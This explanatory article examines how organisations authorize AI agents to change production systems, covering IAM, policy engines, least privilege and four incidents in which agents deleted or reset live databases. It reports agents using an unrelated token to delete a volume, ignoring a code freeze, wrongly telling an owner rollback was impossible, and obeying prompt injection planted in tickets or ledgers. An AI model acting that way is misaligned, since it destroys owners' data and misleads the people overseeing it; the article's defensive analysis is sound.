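# Authorizing AI agents to change production infrastructure: the limits of static permissions, policy engines, consensus and audit logs, and what a check before execution requires

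## How changes to production are normally controlled, and what an agent alters

Production infrastructure is the set of live servers, networks, databases and accounts that users depend on. Engineers constantly restart servers, edit firewall rules, release new code and delete unused storage. Most of these changes go through an application programming interface (API), a fixed list of calls that one program can make to another. A call that alters a system rather than only reading it is a state-changing operation, and organisations place controls on these calls.

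Those controls developed around two kinds of caller, people and the scripts they write. AI agents are now a third kind. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. In a speech on 1 December 2026, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called agents the "new super-users" of online services, according to Rediff's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Unveils Vision For AI Agentic Era* (2026). He also warned that companies that cannot trust an agent's behaviour will only ever give it small, constrained tasks.

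### One deletion, from command to record

An engineer can delete a storage volume on AWS, a virtual disk rented from the cloud provider, by typing `aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id` followed by the volume's identifier. If the command succeeds, it prints nothing, according to AWS's *Use DeleteVolume with a CLI*. The equivalent command for PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line environment, however, requires confirmation unless the user adds an option to suppress it.

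That prompt comes from the tool on the engineer's machine, and the call sent to AWS has no field for it. AWS's *DeleteVolume* reference gives the call two parameters of its own: the volume's identifier and an optional flag named DryRun. With the flag set, AWS only checks whether the caller has the required permissions and doesn't delete the volume. The call has no field for a ticket number or a reason. The only condition on the state of the system is that the volume must be "available", meaning that no virtual machine has it attached. This prevents someone from deleting a disk that a running server is using, but it doesn't distinguish an empty test disk from a detached one that holds the only copy of a company's invoices.

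**Authentication** comes first. The system establishes who is calling, usually from a password, key or token sent with the request. It accepts a valid credential as proof of identity, regardless of who or what holds it.

**Authorization** is the decision on whether a caller may perform an operation on a resource. An **identity and access management (IAM)** system authenticates callers and makes this decision. AWS's *How IAM works* lists what the decision can depend on: the operation, the resource, the caller, the policies that apply, and circumstances such as the time, the network address and any labels on the resource. IAM checks each request against policies that administrators wrote earlier, and ordinarily refuses anything no policy allows. A right that an administrator grants in advance is a **static permission**, and it applies whatever the caller's reason for using it.

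A **policy engine** is software that evaluates a request against written rules and returns an answer such as allow or deny. The rules may have little to do with who sent the request. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* describes an open-source engine that takes a query from a service, evaluates its rules together with whatever data it has, and returns the result. A company could write a rule against deleting any volume labelled "production" outside maintenance hours. Somebody still has to put the engine in the path of the call, for example inside the internal tool staff use to send deletions.

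Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, builds all these checks into one path. A request passes authentication, then authorization, then admission control, where further modules can modify or reject it. Switch's *Access Control*, a guide to Kubernetes, summarizes the three stages as "Who are you?", "Are you allowed to do this?" and "Does this follow the rules?" According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission modules can read the contents of the object that the request would create or modify, which authorization modules cannot. Admission control does not apply to requests that only read objects. A request needs approval from only one authorization module, but a rejection by any admission module ends it.

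A request that passes these checks must then be saved where it will survive a machine failure. Large systems therefore store several copies of their records and keep them in agreement with a **consensus protocol**, a procedure by which a group of servers settles on one sequence of commands. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a protocol under which every server's log ends up with the same commands in the same order even if some servers fail. A cluster of five can keep working after losing any two. Kubernetes clusters keep their state in etcd, a database that relies on Raft (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, 2018).

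AWS volumes also rely on consensus. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how Amazon keeps each volume's replication settings in a group of seven nodes running Paxos, an older protocol. The design was partly inspired by an outage in April 2011, when an incorrectly executed network change made 13% of the volumes in one zone unavailable. The seven nodes protect those settings against hardware and network failures but not against a bad instruction, because they agree on a mistaken command the same way they agree on a sound one. When Ongaro and Ousterhout write that a consensus algorithm never returns an incorrect result, "incorrect" means inconsistent with the shared log, and the algorithm does not check whether anyone should have sent the command.

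The last control is the **audit log**, a record of who did what and when, which a system writes during or after each operation. *How CloudTrail works*, AWS's description of its log service, states that logs arrive about five minutes after a call on average, but does not guarantee this. A deletion may itself take several minutes, but an engineer who watches the delivered logs for mistakes may still learn of this mistake only after the disk is gone.

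### Why scripts and pipelines hold standing access

No step in that chain checks why the volume should be deleted. This was tolerable for a long time because someone had settled the reason before the call was made. A person typing the command knew the reason and might also have recorded it in a ticket, and if a script made the call, the reason was in its code.

Organisations routinely give scripts standing access (credentials that stay valid between uses) and let them run unattended at night. Microsoft engineers who run automation for cloud networks make the case for this in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026). They argue that scheduled jobs, workflow engines and release pipelines (software that tests new code and puts it into service) are suited to standing access because their behaviour is deterministic,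 reviewable and bounded. The same inputs give the same outputs, an auditor can read the source code, and a tester can try the paths through it.

A script might delete every volume that has been detached for thirty days and has no "keep" label. A reviewer can object to the thirty days or ask what happens if the label is missing. Once the reviewer approves the script, every run applies the same condition. One review therefore covers all the later deletions, and a static permission is a reasonable way to express that approval.

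The argument is somewhat idealised. Malik and colleagues write that the execution paths of such software "can be exhaustively tested", which is true of a short script but doubtful for a large pipeline. A script can also do great damage by repeating the same actions in a system that has changed. But its failures are repeatable, so an engineer can reproduce the fault, correct the line and expect the correction to hold.

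Microsoft's own arrangement shows how much the engineers value this property. Playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that people write, review and test before use, may hold limited rights to change things. Agents may not write to the core platform or to network devices, so an agent that finds a fault there has to hand the repair to a playbook.

### What changes when a model chooses the steps

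Garman told the AWS conference that agents are flexible because they are "instructed with intentions and goals" (quoted in ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). An engineer asks for the service to be restored or the storage bill to be reduced, and the model determines which calls to make. People want agents for this flexibility, but it means that a reviewer can no longer check the steps beforehand, because they don't exist until the agent is running.

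As a result, the same request to an agent can lead to different actions. Malik and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's output, differences in the context it is given, and updates to the model itself. An agent that enlarged a full disk on Monday might respond to the next one by deleting old files. A successful test is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but it doesn't establish what the agent will do next time, whereas a test of a script mostly does.

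Text that the agent reads can also redirect it. In **prompt injection**, someone plants instructions in material that the model takes in, and the model acts on them as if they came from its operator. The most important kind in operations is indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text is in data that the agent processes as part of its work. Malik and colleagues give the example of an incident description that triggers unauthorized commands. A ticket might, for instance, report a full disk and, further down, include an instruction to remove the backups first. A script that parsed the ticket would extract the name of the disk and discard the rest. An agent reads the whole ticket, and if it follows the planted instruction, the resulting call carries a genuine credential from a recognised identity. The call passes authentication, and IAM allows it if the agent's role includes deletion.

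Even without an attacker, an agent with a reasonable goal can take a destructive route to it, as when one deleted production data at the software company PocketOS. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an invented case in which an operations agent has to fix a degraded service. The agent proposes to change network rules, which may expose private services; add servers, which may exceed the budget; replace the database passwords, which can lock out applications that still use the old ones; return to an earlier release, which may bring back a security hole; and export diagnostic logs, which may contain personal data. Each step looks plausible on its own, and an experienced engineer might take any of them. IAM would allow every one for a role that holds the rights.

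Agents also alter the timing of a change. A person usually has a moment between deciding on a command and running it, and a cautious organisation extends that moment to allow a review. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, observes that autonomous agents combine proposal and execution in a single step. In the usual design, the model emits a tool call and the surrounding program runs it, so a proposal, meaning an action the agent asks to perform, never exists separately from the action itself.

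### How small error rates accumulate

Agents also take many steps, and a low rate of error per step can become a high rate per task. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the steps are independent of one another, the probability that all *n* of them go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1% the figures run as follows:

| Steps in the task | Probability that every step succeeds |
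|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Garman used the last of these cases in his speech. ITWeb quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops "equates to about a 35% success rate" (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 36.8%). He was introducing a product meant to solve the problem, and the 0.1% was an illustration, not a measurement of any agent.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that one error ruins the task, which is only partly true of real work. If errors cluster in a few runs, more runs will be free of errors at the same average error rate. Agents can also often notice a failed command and try again. An agent that caught and repaired nine errors in ten would have an effective error rate of 0.01%, and would finish 1,000 steps without an unrepaired error about 90% of the time.

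Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on the kind of step, though. It can correct a mistyped query and run it again, but if it deletes the wrong volume, the data is lost unless someone kept a copy. The calculation therefore matters little for an agent that reads logs all day, and much more for one whose steps include irreversible operations. A fault in a script tends to reappear whenever the same conditions recur, so testing has a fair chance of finding it. But if an agent makes an error once in a thousand steps, in a different place each time, a hundred-step test can miss it nine times out of ten.

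### Permission to make a call and a reason to make it

An organisation that lets an agent delete volumes has decided that deletion is sometimes part of the agent's job, but not that a particular volume should be deleted now because of what the agent has just read. When a person or a reviewed script makes a change, someone has supplied the reason before the request arrives, so the controls do not have to assess it. With an agent, the model generates the reason at run time as part of its output, and a valid credential does not show whether that reason is good.

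Two of the papers already mentioned propose a check beyond IAM, but they disagree about what it should assess. He and Yu argue that IAM determines whether an identity can call an API, but cannot determine whether live evidence justifies the proposed action. They want a separate check that weighs such evidence, for instance whether a firewall change fits the outage it is meant to fix. Fatmi agrees that IAM governs who may act and leaves open whether a specific action should run, but deliberately keeps the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope. Fatmi's check compares the exact action with policy and the current state of the system, so that identical inputs always give an identical decision. Judging evidence may catch a bad plan that breaks no rule, but it makes the control depend on fallible judgement again.

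Both papers also propose new systems, so they may understate what existing ones can do. IAM policies can include conditions based on times and labels. Open Policy Agent accepts any structured data that its users supply, which could include the state of a ticket or the age of the latest backup. So a policy engine can help determine whether a deletion is justified, if someone has foreseen the relevant fact, written a rule about it and arranged for trustworthy data to reach the engine in time. The general name for this is pre-execution authorization, meaning a decision on one specific proposed action that is enforced outside the agent before the action runs.

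## What recorded incidents show about each control

Public accounts of four incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 are detailed enough to trace how an agent's action got past the controls. In three, an agent wiped a live database. In the fourth, at Amazon, an agent reportedly deleted a running environment, although Amazon disputes that AI was the cause.

### PocketOS: a valid token and one call

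PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers test changes. The fullest account of what it did is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted the next day.

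The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

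Railway's own account of the call agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the API authenticated the request and ran it, as it would have for a script or a release pipeline. Nobody had broken in. The token was genuine and had permission to delete volumes, and the API checked nothing else.

The two sides disagree about whether the token needed such broad permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says this one had account-wide scope, the broadest of several options, and that PocketOS could have had a token limited to one project or even one environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments but has a stronger case about operations. A project token limits where its holder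 can act, and Abdelwahab describes none that would allow changes to domains but not the deletion of volumes, though Railway's scheme for third-party apps may allow this. A token for staging alone would have protected the database, but one for the production environment, where the domains presumably belonged, might not have.

Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules also warned the agent against destructive actions. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, so on a strict reading it did not cover storage volumes. These rules were text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop tool calls from destroying production systems, but neither account explains why they did not stop this one.

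A person deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The API had no such delay, although Railway added one within days.

Crane believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Crane described them as being in the same "blast radius", meaning the systems and data that a mistaken action can damage. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

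The data was recovered on Sunday, as Crane and Railway both confirmed to Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway were in contact. Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS was therefore disrupted for more than a day but did not permanently lose the database.

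Some press reports differ from these accounts. Techzine wrote, before the later restoration, that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". That would shift some of the blame to whoever gave the command, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions one, and Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

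### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin lost a database in an incident that involved no stray token. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and publishes software from plain-language descriptions, and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles, according to SaaStr.

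The freeze consisted of messages to the agent, eleven of them in capital letters. In a conventional release process, an administrator can enforce a freeze by switching off the pipeline or withdrawing write access, but Lemkin found no equivalent on Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps. The agent violated the freeze again seconds after Lemkin posted the complaint.

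The permissions offered no protection either, because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent needs to write to a development database to test its work, and here that access also let it change customer records.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes as something a rollback would reverse. As at PocketOS, the owner had good reason to think that recoverable data was lost. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the mistake was relying on the agent's word about the damage.

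Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation matters most, because it protects production data even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

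### Opus 5: a live database in place of a disposable one

Separate databases help only if the agent uses the right one. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website while repairing the database's schema, the structure of its tables. The developer had given the agent access to production. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post, adds that the agent was free to run commands and fix problems by itself.

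The command that deleted the data was `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases. To work out what a schema should look like, it could use a **shadow database**, a disposable database that it emptied before replaying the project's saved schema changes in order. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild the tables from an outdated set of changes.

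The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries on the tools the site covers. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared altogether because the saved changes did not include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer it had destroyed the database. The developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database, recovering much of the content from backups and other sources.

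Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published by the company behind Prisma, says that the tool wiped a shadow database on every run without asking. The documentation warned users not to enter the live database's address for the shadow database. An earlier version of Prisma had begun to block its most destructive commands when it detected an agent, until a person consented. But a rule that identifies dangerous commands by name suits this case poorly, because the danger lay in one parameter of a command that people use for planning. An effective rule would have had to recognise that the address belonged to a live database. A human reviewer could also have missed the danger unless the approval prompt clearly identified the database.

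Madden's remedy is a new version of Prisma with no shadow database. The article is partly an advertisement for that version, but removing a hazard protects both people and agents better than warning them about it.

### Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

The Amazon case is the least documented. In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending. In the Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, Rosner-Uddin (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

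Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions. A change like this would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one did not. One senior employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that a misconfigured access role caused the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. The company stressed that the outage affected a single service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

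Both accounts say that an engineer had more power over production than usual practice allowed. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause, but TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, Amazon's argument is sound as far as the permission goes, since a person with that role could have done the same. But the argument does not address whether an engineer repairing a live service would have chosen to delete the environment.

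Amazon also hasn't explained publicly what happened to Kiro's own request for authorization. The engineer may have approved the plan without understanding it, which would be a failure of review, or may have configured Kiro to proceed without asking, which would be a failure of configuration. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that this is hard to reconcile with simple user error. But companies often add a second check after a person makes a mistake, so the new rule is weak evidence about whether AI was to blame.

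The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving an older assistant called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Too little is public about the incident to assess any control.

### The controls side by side

The table shows the controls in each case. The last column is a judgement about what would probably have worked. For Cost Explorer, that judgement depends on the Financial Times account being right.

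| Case | Control | What it checked | Why the action went through | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Railway's API token | Whether the token was valid and covered the volume | The token covered the whole account | A token without access to production volumes |
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent | Nothing; they were text for the model | No outside component enforced them | A confirmation step that the agent could not complete itself |
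| PocketOS | Delay on deletion | Nothing; it gave people time to cancel | It applied in the dashboard but not in the API | The same delay in the API |
| Replit | Code freeze | Nothing; it was an instruction in a chat | The agent could still write to the database | Withdrawal of write access during the freeze |
| Replit | Database access | Whether the agent's session could connect | Development and live data shared one database | Separate databases |
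| Opus 5 | Database credentials | Whether the login was valid and had the necessary rights | The developer had granted access to production | Credentials for a test copy, or read-only access |
| Opus 5 | Prisma's warning about shadow databases | Nothing; it was a line in the documentation | Prisma emptied the database without a prompt | A check of the address against known live databases |
| Cost Explorer | The engineer's role | Whether the role allowed the operations | The role was broader than Amazon intended | A role without the right to delete the environment |
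| Cost Explorer | Kiro's request for authorization | Whether the user agreed, if the default setting was on | Unknown | Approval by someone who understood that the plan included deletion |
| Cost Explorer | Peer review | Nothing; this change did not require it | The engineer could proceed alone | A second engineer with the power to refuse |

The table omits backups and rollback because they cannot stop a deletion, although they determined how much each owner lost in the end. It also omits audit logs and consensus protocols because neither would have blocked any of these actions.

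### Ordinary failures or something new

Many commentators conclude that the agents were incidental. An article on PocketOS published by Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, lists excessive privileges, a missing confirmation step, badly placed backups and the absence of human approval, and says that only the speed was new. The article wrongly states that the deletion request was unauthenticated and that every Railway token had full rights. Correcting these errors arguably strengthens its case, because if narrower tokens were available, an account-wide one was a clearer lapse in access control.

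The repairs also support this reading, because they are old measures that protect against careless people too. Railway began delaying deletions, Replit separated its databases and Amazon required peer review. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to production without peer review, "AI or not". Madden calls the database losses failures of tools, and says that agents make the same mistakes with them as new users do, only faster.

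PocketOS's token had too much power from the day Crane created it, but this did no harm while people used it to manage domains. A script written to manage domains would have kept doing only that. The agent went looking for a credential and used the token for a purpose nobody had considered, and only then did the excess permissions cause harm. At Replit, the agent kept making changes after eleven explicit instructions to stop, which would be extraordinary conduct in an employee.

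Madden blames the tools, noting that when a database tool blocks a risky command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block. The message was written for a person who would stop and think, but an agent trying to finish its task may treat the override as the next step and add it. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables.

Abdelwahab generalises from the PocketOS incident that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, which fits that incident well. Abdelwahab also writes that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on. The Opus 5 case counts against this, since that agent stopped and reported the damage.

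Two security vendors, which both sell products for the problem they describe, disagree in the same way. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*, Aaron Rose of Check Point calls an agent in production "a new kind of identity", while Darren Guccione of Keeper Security sees an access control failure that unconstrained autonomy made possible.

The two readings differ in practice on whether the old measures would be enough. At PocketOS and Replit, the agent had no need to touch the data it destroyed, so tighter access would have prevented the loss without anyone having to judge the agent's reasoning. The other two cases are harder because the agent needed some power to alter production. The Opus 5 developer wanted the live schema repaired, and the engineers at Amazon wanted Kiro to change a running system. Narrower rights might still have excluded the worst step, but otherwise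 someone or something had to examine the proposed action and see that it went further than the task required.

None of these cases shows how often agents cause such damage. They are public because something went wrong and somebody talked about it, in Crane's case in a post with more than 6.8 million views. Nobody has published how many changes agents made without trouble over the same period. Rose believes that many more incidents go unreported, which is plausible, but gives no figure.

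Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but gave no counts. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that an internal Amazon document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference later disappeared. Amazon replied that only one of the recent shopping-site incidents involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. To settle whether agents make mistakes more often than engineers, Amazon or another large operator would have to publish failures per thousand changes for both, comparing similar work done with the same permissions.

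## Giving the agent an identity and only the access its task needs

At PocketOS, a token the founder had created to manage web domains could also delete a production database. This violates the principle of **least privilege**, a long-standing security rule that a caller should hold only the rights its work requires. To apply the rule to an agent, an organisation must decide whose identity the agent presents, which rights come with it and how long those rights last. The IAM system then enforces those decisions on every call.

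### How an IAM system reaches a decision

According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS decides whether to allow each request by comparing its details with the policies that apply. Each statement in a policy allows or denies certain operations on certain resources, sometimes only under stated conditions.

AWS refuses any request that no statement allows, and a matching denial overrides any number of matching allowances. (The account's root user, the owner's original login, starts with full access instead.) In short:

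*permitted* = at least one allowance matches **and** no denial matches

Suppose a company gives a cleanup agent two policy statements. One allows it to delete any storage volume, and the other denies deletion of volumes labelled "production". The agent can delete a volume labelled "staging". It can't delete one labelled "production", because the denial overrides the permission, and it can't create a user account, because no statement allows that. But if somebody forgot to label a production volume, only the first statement applies, and AWS lets the agent delete it. A safer policy would allow deletion only of volumes labelled "staging", so AWS would refuse to delete an unlabelled volume.

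Administrators can attach policies to the caller or, for some services, to the resource. Within one account, either kind can allow a request on its own, unless the other denies it. An engineer who reads only the agent's own policies may therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

### Why one role fits an agent badly

Software on AWS usually acts through a role, an identity with its own policies that a program can take on. A role for a script needs only the calls in the script. A role for an agent has to cover every task that somebody might give it. Here are four tasks for an invented operations agent:

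| Task | Rights it needs |
|---|---|
| Delete unused volumes | List volumes, delete volumes |
| Restart a stuck server | List servers, restart servers |
| Let a partner's address through the firewall | Read firewall rules, edit firewall rules |
| Report on storage costs | List volumes, read billing data |

Each task needs two rights, but the role needs all seven in the table. If *Rᵢ* is the set of rights that task *i* requires, the role must contain the union *R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ*, and every right in that union outside *Rᵢ* is surplus while task *i* runs. The cost report only reads data, yet the agent compiles it with the power to delete volumes, restart servers and edit the firewall. An instruction planted in a billing comment could get the agent to use all three. Each new task that needs a new right also increases the surplus for every existing task.

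Following AWS's advice leads to such a union. AgentCore Gateway, an AWS product that connects agents to tools, runs under a single role, and AWS tells customers to limit that role to what the tools "collectively" require. In the same guidance, AWS recommends narrowing access further for each tool and passing on the user's identity so that the services behind the gateway can apply that user's limits.

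An organisation can also divide a workflow among several agents, each with only the privileges its own actions need. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended this, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). The approach suits the four tasks in the table because somebody could list their calls in advance, but it works much less well for an open-ended request such as "restore the service".

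The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats least privilege for AI agents as an open problem. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions an agent will need to take.

### Whose identity the agent presents

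The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's credentials. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop can then access everything the engineer can, and nothing more, without further setup. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, acknowledges that this is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally, but objects that the agent can then impersonate the user and act with the user's full access.

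*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that when an agent uses a person's credential, every later log shows the action as that person's. An investigator can't tell whether an engineer or the agent deleted a volume. The agent also gets that person's access, which can be just as serious a problem, since an engineer may have built up rights over years that have nothing to do with the agent's job. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event that MeriTalk covered, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

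A shared service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person, at least lets administrators distinguish agents from people in the log. They can also set its permissions independently of any employee's, and jobs can start at night with no user present. But if twenty agents share the account, the log doesn't show which agent acted or for whom. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock adds that service accounts often have broad access and long-lived keys that are rarely replaced. Such keys remain valid after a short task ends and may stay in memory or logs, where someone else can obtain them.

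A shared account also lets people get around the limits on their own access. Bob in customer support may not have permission to restart the production database, but if he can ask an agent whose account does, the agent can restart it for him. Security engineers call this the **confused deputy** problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Many in the industry now favour giving each agent its own identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), an analysis of replies to a separate NIST request for information, found Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others asking for unique, verifiable agent identities with limited authorization and rapid revocation. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, separate identities let an administrator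 see which agent made a call and cut off that agent without stopping the rest.

An agent that exists for ten minutes can't wait for someone to register it. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds controls for agents, describe a system that uses **attestation**. The platform observes facts that the agent can't choose, such as what software is running, where it runs and under which service account. It then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent presents the credential through the encrypted connection, because if it could state its name in the request, it could claim to be a different agent.

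However, giving an agent its own identity doesn't reduce its rights. Twenty agents with separate identities and the same broad policy can do as much as twenty agents sharing one account, and Bob can still ask one of them to restart the database.

### Acting for a user with the rights both hold

Bob's request fails if the agent acts on his behalf and the system permits only what both of them may do. If *U* is the set of the user's rights and *A* the set of the agent's, the agent has only the rights in the intersection *U ∩ A*. Suppose the agent may restart test and production servers but may not delete anything. Bob may restart only test servers, so for Bob the agent can restart only those. Alice, a senior engineer, may restart any server and delete any volume. For her the agent can restart production servers too, but it can't delete volumes because it doesn't have that right itself.

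The usual technical basis is OAuth, a standard that services use to issue access tokens to programs. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, which can grant less access and can name both the user and the agent acting for that user. Silverlock notes that the extension leaves the new token's permissions to the issuing server's policy. An organisation that wants the intersection has to configure it.

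AWS has published an example of this design, in which sales and finance employees use the same agent. When an employee logs in, AWS's service for running agents, AgentCore, issues a token that AWS says binds the user's identity to the agent's. The agent then reads the company's database with credentials that carry the user's department. To reach customer records in Salesforce, an outside service, AgentCore exchanges the token for one that represents the user. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* reports the underlying principle that the agent is "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", and the services it calls enforce the limits regardless of what it requests.

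A salesperson who tricks this agent with a prompt should therefore still get no invoices from the database. The design is weaker for stored documents, where a filter in the application selects the right department's files. AWS recommends separate document stores with their own IAM policies for customers who need stricter isolation.

Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user protects least when the user has broad permissions, as people who ask agents to repair production usually do. A scheduled job has no user making the request, so the organisation has to name a person or system whose standing authority the job carries.

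Limiting access is even harder when people share a conversation. Silverlock imagines an agent that serves both Alice and Bob, where only Alice may see revenue figures. The agent leaks data if it answers Bob from material it read for Alice, but it becomes less useful to Alice if it uses only what both may see. Tokens can record who is acting for whom, but not whose data went into an answer once the model has mixed it together. Silverlock writes that Cloudflare isn't comfortable saying that anyone can build all of this today, and suggests separate sessions for each person or a conservative common set of rights.

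### Rights that expire with the task

Silverlock's remedy for powerful users is to intersect a third set, the rights that the task needs. Somebody writes a template once for each kind of task, for example that an agent reconciling accounts may read certain tables and post to one channel. When a run begins, the system computes

*ceiling = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent service's rights*

and then applies any further limits from the owner of the data. The agent can ask for less than the ceiling but not for more. An action outside it needs a newly authorized task, and any action that the ceiling doesn't name gets a refusal.

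This addresses the union problem because a run of the cost report receives only the rights for cost reports. It also keeps the administrative work manageable, since a company with four kinds of task needs only four templates, even if it runs each one a thousand times a night.

Silverlock's main example is a nightly agent that fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its ceiling lasts ten minutes and includes an operation for contacting the processor's support desk. When the settlement report arrives, the system closes the routes to the processor and the support desk before showing the report to the model. It leaves open the two ledgers and a fixed-format summary with no free text. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey,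 but the system refuses because it removed the right to contact the support desk before the model saw any protected data.

Cloudflare calls the mechanism the **Trust Ratchet** because rights can only shrink during a task. It is mainly meant to stop leaks, so it helps less against damaging changes. An operator could presumably use the same idea to remove an agent's right to delete things once it has read a ticket from outside the company, but this would also disable an agent whose job was to act on such tickets.

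The templates still depend on human judgement. Silverlock proposes reviewing them against records of past runs, but warns that the records can mislead, because a right that no run has used may be needed for a rare recovery, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. The paper describes an architecture and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often templates grant too little or too much access in practice.

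The credential should expire when the task does. NIST warns that an ordinary API key or **bearer token** works for anyone who holds it. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. Tying the token to a secret key adds protection, because the program must prove with each request that it has the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

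But an expiry time does little to limit what the agent does during the task. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token would have left enough time for it.

### Keeping other credentials out of reach

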